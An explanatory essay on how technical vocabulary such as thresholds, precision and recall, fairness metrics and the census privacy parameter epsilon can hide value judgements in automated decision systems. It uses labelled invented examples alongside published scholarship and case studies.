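# How technical jargon can hide the value choices in automated systems

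## Technical decisions that are also value decisions

Governments and companies use automated systems to help select, for example, which benefit claims get a second look or which job applicants reach an interview. Whoever builds such a system has to choose what it predicts, which data it learns from, and how high a score must be to trigger action. These are implementation decisions, meaning choices people make while building or configuring a system. Organisations usually treat them as a matter for engineers.

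Some technical decisions are also value judgements, which are decisions about which outcomes, people or rights should count for more. Technical facts alone cannot settle them. One example is how many honest claimants a welfare department may investigate to catch one dishonest one, which the software stores as a number in a settings file. Engineers have specialised words for that number and its effects. Critics worry that this jargon keeps policymakers (the legislators, ministers, agency officials and board members with authority over a system, most of them without technical training) from noticing that anyone is making a value judgement at all.

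Several scholars hold that engineering choices can carry values. *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (2022) sets out six value-laden decisions behind systems that act on predictions, and describes the values as "typically hidden in the technical details of the implementation". Mulligan and Bamberger (2019) want agencies that make policy through system design to follow the same procedures as for any other policy. Butler (2025), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government*, points out that a senior official cannot review the thousands of individual decisions staff take every day, but could feasibly take the few design decisions that shape all of them. Butler also warns that design and implementation overlap, because operators keep adjusting a system after its launch, so implementation decisions can come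 at any point in its life.

### Parameters, thresholds and targets

A parameter is a number that designers set to control how a system behaves. In differential privacy, a mathematical standard for publishing statistics, one parameter limits how much the results can reveal about any one person. In a driverless car, a parameter might set how long the software spends reconciling data from its sensors before the car acts. In *Accuracy-Efficiency Trade-Offs and Accountability in Distributed ML Systems*, Cooper, Levy and De Sa (2020) give the example of a pedestrian directly ahead, where an extra half-second spent making certain would be catastrophic. With a pothole further up the road, it could be safer to slow down and find out how deep it is. They compare this trade-off between accuracy and speed to a dial. The right setting depends on which risks people will accept, and on whose behalf.

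A threshold is the score above which a system acts on a case. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a teaching page for programmers, explains it with a spam filter that gives each email a probability of being spam. With the threshold at 0.5, emails scored 0.51 and 0.99 both go to the spam folder, but with the threshold at 0.95, only the second one does. A false positive means acting on a case that the system should have left alone (a real email in the spam folder), and a false negative means leaving alone a case that called for action (spam in the inbox). Raising the threshold usually gives fewer false positives and more false negatives. Google's page advises against a threshold of 0.5 when one kind of mistake is worse than the other, even though 0.5 can look like the neutral choice.

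Before anyone can set a threshold, someone has to choose the target variable, the measurable quantity that a system predicts in place of the thing people care about. A lender cares whether a borrower is reliable, but nobody can measure that, so the lender predicts default instead. The lender then has to decide how many months of missed payments count as default, as *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (2023) notes. The same paper describes a study by Obermeyer and colleagues of a health-care system that used patients' costs as its target, which led to racial disparities that a different target would have avoided. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019) similarly notes that an employer might have another hiring target that serves the business at least as well and does less harm to a protected group.

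*FairTargetSim* (2024) describes two ways organisations overlook the value choice in a target. Developers take the target as given and worry about data quality instead, and managers in non-technical roles either do not understand what the target implies or do not know that anyone chose it. This description introduces a piece of teaching software, so it is better read as an informed complaint than as a finding about managers. Participants quoted in the *Report on the Designing Accountable Software Systems Workshop* (2026) similarly complained that judgements about what to measure come to look objective once they are built into an algorithm.

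### An invented example: two settings for a fraud detector

Every figure in this example is invented. A welfare department receives 10,000 benefit claims, of which 500 are fraudulent. Its software gives each claim a score, and staff investigate every claim above the threshold. The department is choosing between a lower threshold, Setting A, and a higher one, Setting B.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
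|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged | 1,000 | 400 |
| Frauds caught | 400 | 250 |
| Honest people investigated (false positives) | 600 | 150 |
| Frauds missed (false negatives) | 100 | 250 |
| Precision | 40% | 62.5% |
| Recall | 80% | 50% |

Precision is the share of flagged cases that are what the system was looking for. Under Setting A, 400 of the 1,000 flagged claims are fraudulent, so precision is 40%. Recall is the share of all real cases that the system finds. Setting A finds 400 of the 500 frauds, so recall is 80%. Raising one tends to lower the other. *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023), from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, explains that an organisation which tries to find as many real cases as possible may get more false positives as a result.

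An engineer might tell the department's board that moving from Setting B to Setting A raises recall from 50% to 80% and lowers precision from 62.5% to 40%. In plain words, the department would catch 150 more frauds and investigate 450 more honest people. Choosing A means accepting three extra wrongful investigations for each extra fraud caught.

One obvious way to compare the two settings is by accuracy, the share of all claims that the system gets right. Setting A gets 9,300 of the 10,000 claims right, or 93%, and Setting B gets 96%. But a system that flags nobody scores 95%, which is higher than Setting A, even though it catches no fraud. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) shows that ranking systems by accuracy amounts to treating both kinds of mistake as equally bad. Its example is criminal sentencing, where this would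 put wrongful imprisonment on a par with wrongful release. That is a value judgement, even if nobody intended to make one. The paper also reports a survey of 2,610 papers from three research conferences held in 2024, in which accuracy was the most common measure at two of the three.

The settings can also be compared by weighting each kind of mistake. Suppose that missing a fraud is *w* times as bad as investigating an honest person. Setting A misses 150 fewer frauds than Setting B but investigates 450 more honest people. It is therefore better if 150*w* is more than 450, which means *w* is more than 3. Below 3, Setting B is better, and at exactly 3 they tie.

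Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, gives a general formula. If correct decisions cost nothing, the best threshold is the cost of a false positive divided by the combined cost of a false positive and a false negative. With costs of 1 for a false positive and 3 for a false negative, which *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) also uses in its illustration, the threshold is 1/(1+3), so staff should investigate any claim with at least a 25% chance of being fraudulent. In the invented figures, 150 of the 600 extra claims that Setting A flags are fraudulent, which is also 25%.

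The formula calculates a threshold from how bad one kind of mistake is relative to another, but it does not supply that ratio. Long, whose example is pretrial detention, doubts that a single ratio is the right thing to look for, because some mistakes violate rights as well as cause harm, some of the harm falls on families and bystanders, and a decision-maker may reasonably want to be cautious about risk. Long concludes that thresholds are "value-laden" under any moral theory.

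The ratio also depends on what happens to a person after the flag, which error tables don't show. If an investigation means one polite letter, 450 extra letters may be acceptable. Butler describes a much worse case. After a television programme exposed cheating in an English-language test for student visas, the exam provider ran a voice-recognition algorithm over its recordings and flagged 97% of 58,000 results as fraudulent, a share Butler calls implausibly high. The Home Office relied on the algorithm's findings to withdraw thousands of visas, so someone wrongly flagged could lose the right to stay in the country.

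The engineer's work is still not arbitrary, because measuring precision and recall takes skill. If a third setting caught more frauds and troubled fewer honest people, expertise alone would be enough to recommend it. A value judgement is needed when improving one figure worsens the other. *The Hidden Governance in AI*, by Jacobs and Mulligan in The Regulatory Review, lists a preference between false positives and false negatives among the clear candidates for public input.

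### Secrecy, complexity and vocabulary

Suppose the department's board approves Setting A without discussing the 450 honest people. This could have happened in several quite different ways.

The board might never have seen the figures because the department or its supplier kept them secret. Or the model's many interacting parts might have made it too complex for anyone, including the engineers, to trace why a given claim scored high. The claim about jargon concerns a third possibility, that the board had a paper with the precision and recall of both settings on its first page, but the vocabulary led it to approve the "higher-recall operating point" as a technical matter.

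In the vocabulary case, the paper's four percentages are all a reader needs to work out the three-to-one trade. For every 100 frauds, Setting A catches 80 and, at 40% precision, also flags 120 honest people, while Setting B catches 50 and flags 30 honest people. Setting A therefore catches 30 more frauds but flags 90 more honest people. Anyone who knows the terms can work this out in a minute, but a board member who has never seen them probably won't realise there is a calculation to do.

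The philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2016) summarises a similar division by the scholar Jenna Burrell, who distinguishes three sources of opacity (outsiders' inability to see or follow a system's workings): someone's intent, the audience's lack of technical expertise, and the nature of the system itself. Vocabulary is a narrower matter than lack of expertise. A board member who never learns to read code can still understand a sentence about 450 honest people. The obstacle is the technical wording, which somebody could change in an afternoon.

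In institutions, these causes are hard to separate. In October 2026 the British MP Ben Spencer asked the Department for Work and Pensions how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, what proportion were upheld, and how the rates differed between protected groups. His second question asked for the models' precision in ordinary English. The department replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and it gave no proportion. Four weeks later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing an AI model to identify claims for review, with staff making all the decisions.

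Both statements can be true, because a review is not a fraud investigation and a referral that passes through a member of staff is not direct. But an MP who does not know how the department uses "review", "refer" and "directly" could not tell from the answer whether a model's threshold would affect which constituents get a review. That may be partly secrecy, partly a complicated process and partly vocabulary, but nothing in the exchange indicates that anyone chose the words to mislead.

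Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, argues that complexity does not make a system inscrutable. Aircraft systems are complex too, yet their makers give firm guarantees about how they perform. When outsiders cannot understand a system, Kroll argues, it is because the people who control it chose to build or run it that way. If so, much of what passes for complexity is closer to secrecy, and the same could be said of a board paper that nobody on the board can understand. This seems right about responsibility but helps less with diagnosis. An engineer who writes "recall" out of habit and one who writes it to avoid an argument produce the same paper, and the remedy for one may not work for the other.

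Technical and value decisions also overlap in well-meant advice. In its guidance, the ICO explains the two errors plainly for a CV filter, where a false negative means that a qualified candidate misses a job opportunity. It also advises compliance staff who are unsure of the statistical terms to consult their technical colleagues. That is sensible, but the compliance officer's view of the choice then depends on how a colleague describes it.

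### A form of the claim that evidence could refute

One testable claim is that describing the same choice in different words changes how likely the people with authority over it are to recognise it as a value judgement. The broader claim that "jargon hides values" is too loose to test.

The fraud example suggests a test. A researcher could describe the choice between A and B to one group of officials in terms of precision and recall, and to a comparable group in terms of frauds caught and honest people investigated, then ask both groups whether the decision belongs to the engineers or to them. If the first group leaves the decision to the engineers more often, the wording made a difference. If both groups do so at the same rate, the reason is something other than vocabulary, perhaps deference to experts or lack of time.

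The two descriptions have to carry the same information, or the test will measure the effect of disclosure. They also have to be fair. "Investigates 450 more honest people" and "lets 150 more fraudsters go" are both plain English, but each biases the reader against a different setting. The test should measure whether officials recognise the value judgement, not whether they agree with it. An official who understands the three-to-one trade and still chooses Setting A has made that judgement openly, so that case does not support the claim.

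The claim also doesn't specify which description works better. It might be the plain one, as critics of jargon expect. But "false positive" is also jargon, and a department without the term may never have thought to count the honest people it investigates.

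## The argument: how specialised words hide a choice

The argument against jargon starts with a law or policy that leaves a question open, such as how sure a department must be before it investigates a claimant. Software can't run with the question open, so whoever builds the system answers it and records the answer as a setting, a formula or a technical term. A policymaker later sees the setting, takes it for an engineering decision and leaves it alone.

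Scholars have shown in some detail how value judgements get into technical work. They have shown much less about how the wording affects readers, and mostly reason from examples there.

### How value judgements get into technical work

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, people want far more certainty that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

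Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept anything. They can report a probability and let someone else decide what to do about it. Similarly, in many automated systems the model produces a score, and the threshold is a separate setting. But someone still has to choose that threshold, or the system will use the supplier's default.

Heather Douglas argued in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that the judgement starts well before anyone reports a probability. In one of her cases, research on whether dioxins cause cancer, pathologists who examined the same slides of rat liver disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Counting the borderline slides as tumours risks a false alarm about the chemical, while not counting them risks missing a real danger. Either way, the probability that Jeffrey wanted scientists to report already reflects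 a preference between these errors.

In *Procurement as Policy*, Mulligan and Bamberger (2019) make a similar case about government software, with examples of five design choices that embed policy. The first is what a system optimises for, along with the assumptions about people that go with it. In 2002 the United States Department of Agriculture barred several grocery shops that mostly served Muslim East African families from accepting food stamps, a form of federal food aid. It did so because its software had found suspicious patterns in the shops' card records, including large purchases minutes apart and totals in whole dollars.

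The reporter Florangela Davila found innocent explanations. Women from these communities often shopped in twos and threes. Families without cars made fewer, bigger trips and might buy a whole goat, spending as much as $150. Customers also tended to order meat by the dollar rather than by the pound. The software assumed that fraud looks the same in every community. Mulligan and Bamberger argue that choosing between one model for everybody and separate models for different groups is a policy decision.

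The target variable is another of their five. Nobody can observe whether a released prisoner commits another crime, so risk tools predict re-arrest, which also depends on whom the police watch. The type of model is also one of the five. PredPol, a product that dozens of American police departments have used to predict where crimes will happen, uses mathematics from the study of earthquakes. The theory is that one crime sets off others nearby, as an earthquake sets off aftershocks. But crimes may not fade with time and distance as aftershocks do, and people don't report all of them.

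The fourth choice is the training data, the past cases from which a system learns. Reviewers in California examined COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely offenders are to be arrested again, and found that the data left out eight groups of inmates with potentially greater needs, including people with mental health classifications. This choice also covers how a tool uses a protected characteristic. When a Wisconsin defendant named Loomis challenged COMPAS, the US government's lawyer agreed that using gender in sentencing scores raised a serious constitutional question, but advised the Supreme Court not to take the case, partly because "it is unclear how COMPAS accounts for gender."

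The last of the five is how staff and system interact. Some jurisdictions require a judge who departs from a risk score to give reasons on the record. Giving reasons takes time and exposes the judge to blame if a released person commits a crime, so the rule encourages judges to follow the score even though it is officially only advice.

These cases are good evidence that design choices make policy, but weaker evidence that specialised words hide them. The trouble at the Department of Agriculture was an assumption about shopping, and the account doesn't mention anyone misreading a technical term. In the COMPAS case, the main obstacle was that the supplier kept the details secret. Mulligan and Bamberger themselves put most of the blame on the way agencies buy software.

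### What the words add

Words can mislead in several ways, most simply by being unfamiliar. *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (Abebe, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) describes a programme of subsidies for households that a sudden loss of income could push into hardship. A "min-sum" objective keeps the expected number of households in hardship as low as possible. A "min-max" objective makes hardship as unlikely as possible for the worst-off household. The two objectives can rank households for subsidies in exactly opposite orders.

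In an invented example, a subsidy can go to only one of two families. It would cut the first family's chance of hardship from 90% to 80%, or the second's from 50% to 10%. Min-sum gives it to the second family, because that prevents more hardship overall. Min-max gives it to the first, because that family is at greater risk. An official asked to approve "a min-max objective" is choosing between two defensible ideas of what the state owes poor people, but couldn't tell that from the phrase.

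Ordinary words with a technical meaning may be worse, since readers rarely think to look them up. Courts use "risk assessment" tools to help decide whether to release people before trial. Abebe and colleagues explain that the legally relevant risk is that the defendant will flee or violently harm someone. Some of the tools instead predict whether the person will miss an appointment, which people often do because they have no transport or have mixed up the date. Similarly, statisticians call an estimate "biased" if it is wrong in a consistent direction. A tool could predict arrests without bias in that sense and still reproduce the prejudices in how police make them. "Accuracy" also sounds like praise, but an accuracy score counts false alarms and missed cases as equally bad.

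A number can hide a trade-off that people would argue about if they saw it. Amazon's face-recognition product, Rekognition, came with a default confidence threshold of 80%. Researchers from the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil-rights group, used that default to compare members of Congress with a database of arrest photographs. As Mulligan and Bamberger recount, the software wrongly matched 28 members, a disproportionate number of them African-American or Latino. Amazon's documentation recommended a threshold of 99% or above for many police uses, but an officer might well think 80% was high enough.

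Specialised words can also give harsh effects mild names. When COMPAS wrongly rates an arrestee as high-risk, the error is called a "false positive". Kroll describes an audit by the news organisation ProPublica, which found that the tool made this error nearly twice as often for black arrestees as for white ones. A person wrongly rated high-risk may have to post bail when none is warranted, and may then find it harder to mount a defence.

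Carol Cohn's *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (1987), the best-known study of mild labels, describes the language of American nuclear strategists, with whom she spent a year. They called attacks on cities "countervalue" attacks and the people killed "collateral damage". Cohn learned the vocabulary, expecting to argue with the strategists in their own terms, but found that it gave her almost no way to state her objections. When she went back to plain English, they treated her as ignorant or naive. This is one observer's account of one community, but it suggests that teaching policymakers the jargon may not solve the problem, because a board could learn exactly what "false positive" means and stop picturing the person in the cell.

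The label "implementation" also changes which procedure applies. American agencies that make policy must normally publish a proposal and invite comments, but the law exempts matters of agency management and contracts. The Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, has said that its predictive modelling is "internal enforcement policy" and does not need public feedback. In an earlier article, *Saving Governance-By-Design* (2018), Mulligan and Bamberger argue that political choices "recede from the political" once they become part of a technology.

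American courts have sometimes rejected the label. In *Hoctor*, a regulation required "appropriate" fencing around dangerous animals, and an internal Department of Agriculture memorandum required the fence to be eight feet high. The court held that the department could not make such a rule so informally. Judge Richard Posner reasoned that the more specific a number is, the harder it is to believe that the regulation already contained it. In *Pickus*, a federal court took the same view of a parole board's scoring formula, which the board had described as general guidance. The same court later sent a decision about carbon monoxide monitors in mines back to the agency because officials had analysed false negatives but ignored false positives.

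Anyone can understand an eight-foot fence, so plainer wording would not have helped. The department's choice of category kept the decision away from the public. In each of these cases somebody noticed the rule and sued, which is much harder when the rule is a setting inside a supplier's product.

### What people mean by "fair"

The makers of a system can truthfully claim "fairness" in senses that conflict. In *This Thing Called Fairness*, Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues (2019) compared how different disciplines use the word. Philosophers have treated fairness as a trait of character, as a duty, and as whatever produces the most good overall. John Rawls tied it to the society people would choose if they did not know their own place in it.

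American discrimination law has two main ideas of unfairness. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race. Disparate impact means applying a neutral-looking rule that harms a protected group more than others, unless the rule serves a legitimate need that a less harmful rule could not reasonably meet. Lawyers also call a process fair when people can see the evidence against them and answer it. Social scientists are more likely to ask how a group came to be disadvantaged, and some object to treating race as a variable that an analyst can simply remove from the data.

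Computer scientists often define fairness as a statistic. The simplest version is demographic parity, which requires a system to accept the same share of each group. Mulligan and colleagues show how badly this measure can fail. Suppose a model assesses men on their merits and accepts 80% of them. For each woman, the system picks a random number from one to ten and rejects her if it is nine or ten. It accepts 80% of women too, so it satisfies demographic parity without assessing any of them.

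Other definitions are based on errors, and these can contradict each other. In another invented example, there are two groups of 100 people. In the first group 50 people will be arrested again, and in the second 20 will. A tool has the same recall (80%) and the same precision (80%) for both groups. It flags 50 people in the first group, of whom 40 are arrested again, and 20 in the second, of whom 16 are. Among the people who are not arrested again, it wrongly flags 10 out of 50 in the first group, or 20%, and four out of 80 in the second, or 5%. So long as the arrest rates differ and the tool makes mistakes, better engineering cannot make recall, precision and the rate of wrongful flags all equal for both groups.

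The dispute over COMPAS roughly followed this pattern. A given score was meant to indicate the same level of risk for everyone, while ProPublica's audit examined who was wrongly rated high-risk. Mulligan and colleagues argue that the dispute was bitter partly because people didn't say which kind of fairness they were assessing. They suggest treating each statistical criterion as a check for one kind of unfairness, not as a definition of fairness.

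A supplier could therefore tell a board that a tool "is fair", have figures to support the claim, and leave the board believing something the figures don't measure. Mulligan and colleagues drew on the literature and their own experience of interdisciplinary meetings. They show that the meanings differ, but not how often a policymaker picks the wrong one.

### Models, assumptions and parameters

Much of the debate about computing and values concerns how engineers represent a problem, for example by using re-arrest as a measure of reoffending. Judson and Feigenbaum (2022) worry about smaller technical details that get less attention, which they sort into the three classes named in their title, *On Heuristic Models, Assumptions, and Parameters*.

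A heuristic model is a simplified setting that researchers use because the mathematics of the real one is too hard. Cryptographers sometimes prove that a security scheme works in an idealised setting, knowing that in odd cases an insecure scheme can have the same kind of proof. They use "assumption" to mean a technical statement that researchers believe but have not proved. Practical encryption depends on the assumption that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any attacker to solve. Such assumptions can fail suddenly. SIKE, a candidate in an American competition for new encryption standards, had reached the fourth round when two researchers found a way to break it within a day on a laptop.

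Parameters carry the most obvious social weight. Judson and Feigenbaum's clearest example is an algorithm by Celis and colleagues for ranking things fairly, such as image search results. For the first *k* places in the ranking, somebody sets a lower bound *L* and an upper bound *U* on the number that may go to members of a given group:

*L* ≤ group members in the top *k* ≤ *U*

The algorithm then finds the most useful ranking that stays within the bounds. An example with invented figures shows what it can and can't settle. An employer uses it to choose ten applicants out of 100 and wants the highest total score. Thirty of the applicants belong to an under-represented group, but with no bounds only one of them makes the top ten, in sixth place with a score of 84. The four people below her are from outside the group and score 83, 82, 81 and 80. The group's next four highest scorers have 78,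 76, 74 and 71.

| Lower bound for the top ten | Group members in the top ten | Group members in the top five | Total score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 27 |

A lower bound of three would match the group's share of the applicants, while a bound of five might match its share of the local population. The mathematics shows that the first bound loses seven points and the second 27, and it would also show if a bound were impossible to meet. It can't determine whether the loss is justified. The points may not be a real loss, since the scores come from some earlier process that could be biased against the group. Where in the ranking to set bounds is a further decision, and it is easy to miss. The top five places still all go to people from outside the group, so a recruiter who reads only the first five names will notice no difference unless somebody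 also sets a bound for *k* = 5.

Judson and Feigenbaum write that "there is no mathematical basis on which to make this choice." They also praise these bounds for being easy to explain. Anyone can understand "at least three of the first ten", and a legislature or a court could argue about it in the usual way, but the danger is that nobody tells them the bound is there.

They list six hazards that such details create:

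1. They are obscure. People without technical training may not know that a given model, assumption or parameter exists, let alone what it does.
2. They look more objective than they are. People say that engineers *design* algorithms and *write* programs, which makes the human choice obvious. A Greek letter in a formula looks like something the mathematics requires.
3. Some are very hard to understand. One example is a parameter that sets how strong an attacker an image-recognition model should withstand, such as someone putting stickers on a stop sign to fool a driverless car. A higher setting gives more protection, but the model also gets worse at telling similar things apart. It is hard to imagine a public process that could turn people's views on that into a number.
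4. Many are impossible to prove wrong on technical grounds, and no technical test captures every way they could fail. This affects engineers as well as outsiders, because an engineer who wants to reassure the public has no calculation to point to.
5. Few researchers study them. Inventing a new method brings more professional reward than working out how to set the parameters of an old one, and computer scientists may assume that this is somebody else's job.
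6. They are a weak point in regulation. If a law required search engines to reduce bias, a company could adopt the fair-ranking algorithm, choose bounds that changed almost nothing, and say that it had complied. Governments can exploit the same weakness. In the 1990s the United States allowed companies to export encryption only with keys short enough to break.

Vocabulary is only part of the problem. Clearer writing would help with obscurity and false objectivity, and somewhat with difficulty, but it would do little about research incentives or a company that picks weak bounds on purpose.

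Judson and Feigenbaum have some evidence that even experts leave these details out. They looked at three influential articles on computing and law, all by technically knowledgeable authors, and found that all three barely discuss them. One reports a trade-off between fairness and usefulness without mentioning that its source proposed parameters for adjusting it. Judson and Feigenbaum think such omissions were sensible for an audience of lawyers, but if each article reasonably leaves the parameters out, they never come up. This is a small sample, and the articles were chosen to make a point.

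They also describe obscure choices that received excellent scrutiny. In the encryption competition, rival teams spent years publicly attacking each other's assumptions and parameters. That worked partly because nearly everyone wants encryption to be secure, so one good answer can serve them all. Experts attacking the bounds in a fair-ranking algorithm would not converge on the right number of places for the group, however many of them took part.

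### Replies to the argument

Coyle and Weller (2020) argue in *"Explaining" machine learning reveals policy challenges* that automation may expose policy trade-offs that were previously implicit, because a system's objectives have to be made explicit. Politicians can promise to be both tough and compassionate without saying how they would balance the two, but a programmer has to be told how much weight to give each.

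This reply is right that ordinary political language also hides choices, often on purpose. Diane Coyle develops the point in Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy* (2020), with the example of emergency loans to businesses during the pandemic. Legislators can agree on criteria for a loan scheme without deciding whether the money should go to the firms with the most employees or to those most likely to repay. To automate the scheme, somebody has to specify whether the objective is to save jobs, maximise repayments, or give each some weight.

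Coyle is not sure that making aims explicit is always good for democracy. Compromises, she says, "work by politely ignoring inconvenient contradictions", and people who disagree about whether prison is for punishment or rehabilitation can still agree on sentencing guidelines. If legislators want to keep the aim vague but the software needs a precise one, the person writing the software will probably supply it. The code then contains an explicit value judgement that the legislators left implicit. Coyle and Weller regard some of the hardest problems as non-technical ones about the accountability of the organisations that use these systems.

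Abebe and colleagues are more hopeful. Instructions such as "the best interests of the child" or "the most qualified applicant" leave much to the judgment of whoever applies them, and personal prejudice can affect the decision unnoticed. Because algorithms need exact instructions, they "may help to lay bare the stakes of decision-making" and give people something definite to dispute. Even if the model is too complicated to follow, outsiders can still discuss what it predicts and how much risk counts as high.

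The subsidy example supports them. Officials who had only ever talked about "helping struggling families" might never have realised that helping the most families and helping the worst-off family were different aims. The unfamiliar terms min-sum and min-max separate these aims, which the plain phrase had blurred. Similarly, "false positive" is a clinical term, but ProPublica found the disparity in its COMPAS audit by measuring false positives.

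Abebe and colleagues concede that having to make a decision doesn't mean making it openly or inclusively. Designers tend to use whatever data they already have, and values that are hard to measure may be left out. Judson and Feigenbaum reply directly that if a system's effect depends on subjective parameters that few people understand, it's hard to know what values the system contains, so there is less to contest than there appears to be. So the people doing formal work can reliably see the choice, but whether anyone else can see it depends on somebody translating the work. Critics of jargon would say that this translation is missing.

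Kroll blames inscrutability on the power of the people who control a system, not on its complexity. Some legal scholars instead call a system inscrutable when its rules are too complex, numerous and interdependent for anyone to inspect in practice, a definition by Selbst and Barocas that Strandburg (2019) quotes in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automatic Decision Tools*. The people in control decided that the system was fit for its purpose, and they had reasons. Reviewers can ask who set the requirements, which alternatives those people considered and why they rejected them, without having to follow the calculations.

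Kroll concedes that information about a system's design almost always exists but generally doesn't reach the people who need it for review. He also accepts that choosing between conflicting values is a political decision, and that authorities sometimes have all the data they need and fail to act. That last point counts against the jargon argument, because clearer wording will not move an official who doesn't want to know about 450 wrongly investigated people.

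His account fits some people better than others. A defendant with a COMPAS score has no power over the tool, and it makes sense to say that his lack of power keeps him from learning how it works. A minister or a board member is formally in charge and could demand a plain explanation, but may not do so because nothing in the document they are given looks like a question for them. Kroll would probably call that a failure of responsibility, and it may be one, but it is also what the critics of jargon predict.

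## The United States census: a privacy parameter and a ban on noise

The 2020 United States census is an unusual test of the argument against jargon, because the officials in charge published their most important parameter, tried hard to explain it and asked for comments. The stakes were also high, since census figures determine how many seats each state has in Congress, and officials use them to draw voting districts and distribute federal money.

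### From swapping households to adding noise

Title 13, the federal law that governs the census, forbids the Census Bureau to publish anything that would let readers identify a particular person's or business's answers. Bureau staff swear a lifelong oath to keep those answers confidential. This protection developed gradually, according to *Differential Perspectives* (boyd and Sarathy, 2022). Until 1840, marshals posted the results in the town square so that neighbours could correct mistakes, which made people wary of answering. From 1850, officials kept individual records mostly closed, at first by custom and later by law. An emergency law lifted the protection during the Second World War, and officials used census data to help intern Americans of Japanese ancestry.

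Title 13 doesn't specify how hard it must be to identify someone, and removing names isn't enough. If a table shows one Korean woman over 80 on a city block, her neighbours know who she is and can look up whatever else the tables reveal about her. In 1970 the bureau withheld some tables to prevent this. For 1990 it was under pressure to publish figures for every block in the country, so it began swapping households.

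Staff chose households that stood out and swapped their records with those of nearby households. The two households had the same number of adults and children, so each block kept its total population and voting-age population, but other details, such as race, could end up in the wrong place. The bureau kept the specifics secret because they would have helped an attacker undo the swaps, but boyd and Sarathy infer from a technical presentation that the national swapping rate in 2010 was between 2% and 4%.

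Computer scientists had meanwhile found a more serious problem. In 2003 they proved that anyone with enough statistics about a database can reconstruct it. Published tables work like equations, and with enough of them an attacker can solve for the individual records. The bureau publishes billions of statistics. Executives told boyd and Sarathy that its leaders were already worried in 2010, but it was too late to build a replacement for its traditional methods. John Abowd, who became the bureau's chief scientist, later led a team that tested the 2010 tables against such an attack. According to JASON's *Consistency of Data Products*, a report by scientists who advise the government, attacks of this kind convinced the bureau that its traditional methods were no longer sufficient. In 2018 the bureau announced that the 2020 census would use differential privacy.

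### What epsilon does

Differential privacy is a mathematical condition that a method of publishing statistics either meets or fails. Take two versions of a database, *D* and *D′*, that differ only in one person's record, and let *S* be any set of results that the method *M* might publish. The method is differentially private, with parameter epsilon (*ε*), if for every such pair and every *S*

Pr[*M*(*D*) is in *S*] ≤ exp(*ε*) × Pr[*M*(*D′*) is in *S*]

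Here exp(*ε*) means *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *ε*. Changing one person's answers must not make any published result much more or less likely, and epsilon sets how large a change is allowed. At zero, the results can't depend on anybody's answers, which makes them useless. The bureau's system used a slightly looser version of the definition, which allows a tiny chance that the limit fails.

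An invented example shows how random noise achieves this. Seven residents of a block are Native American. A neighbour knows about six of them and thinks the seventh, Ana, is equally likely to be Native American or not. An exact count would tell him whether she is, so the software adds a random whole number to the count. This number is zero with probability 1/3, +1 or −1 with probability 1/6 each, +2 or −2 with probability 1/12 each, and so on, with the probability halving at every step.

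Suppose the published count is seven. The chance of that result is 1/3 if the true count is seven, but 1/6 if it is six. The neighbour should now think it twice as likely as not that Ana is Native American, so his estimate rises from 50% to 67%. No published count can change his odds by more than a factor of two. That corresponds to an epsilon of 0.69, since exp(0.69) is about 2. Other settings give different results:

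| Epsilon | Chance the published count is exactly right | Chance it is wrong by more than two | Highest the neighbour's 50% estimate can go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 78% | 52% |
| 0.69 | 33% | 17% | 67% |
| 2.3 | 82% | 0.2% | 91% |

None of these rows is mathematically better than the others. Each further statistic about the block gives the neighbour another clue, and in the simplest accounting the epsilons add up. The bureau therefore calls its total epsilon a "privacy-loss budget" and divides it among its tables.

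### Why 19.61 tells a layperson almost nothing

The Data Stewardship Executive Policy Committee, a group within the Census Bureau, chose the total privacy-loss budget. The bureau's *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets* (2021) gives the settings for the early test releases, which applied the new method to 2010 data, and mentions more than 600 experimental runs. The Census Bureau (2021) announced the final figure of 19.61 on June 9, 2021.

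| Release | Epsilon for people | Epsilon for housing | Total | Most that the odds about one person can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First four tests, 2019–2020 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 90 times |
| Test of April 2021 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 12.2 | about 199,000 times |
| Final setting, June 2021 | 17.14 | 2.47 | 19.61 | over 328 million times |

Most of the final increase went to population totals and race and ethnicity figures for groups of blocks and larger areas. Data users had complained about errors in the figures for tribal areas, small towns and racially mixed places. Some also wanted nearly perfect figures for single blocks, but the committee refused. Ron Jarmin, the bureau's acting director, said the decisions "strike the best balance" between usable detail and its legal duty to protect privacy.

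Epsilon is an exponent, so when it rose from 12.2 to 19.61, the limit on what someone could learn became about 1,650 times looser. A reader who knows only the two numbers would probably see an increase of about 60%. The bureau did call the new figure "exponentially higher", but many people use that phrase to mean "a lot".

The last column of the table gives an upper limit for the worst case, not a forecast. How the bureau divides its privacy budget can matter as much as the total. If it had used all 19.61 on the single count in Ana's block, that count would be wrong about once in 164 million attempts. The bureau instead spread the budget over a great many tables, so the figures for small places contained real errors, and the risk to most people may be far below the limit.

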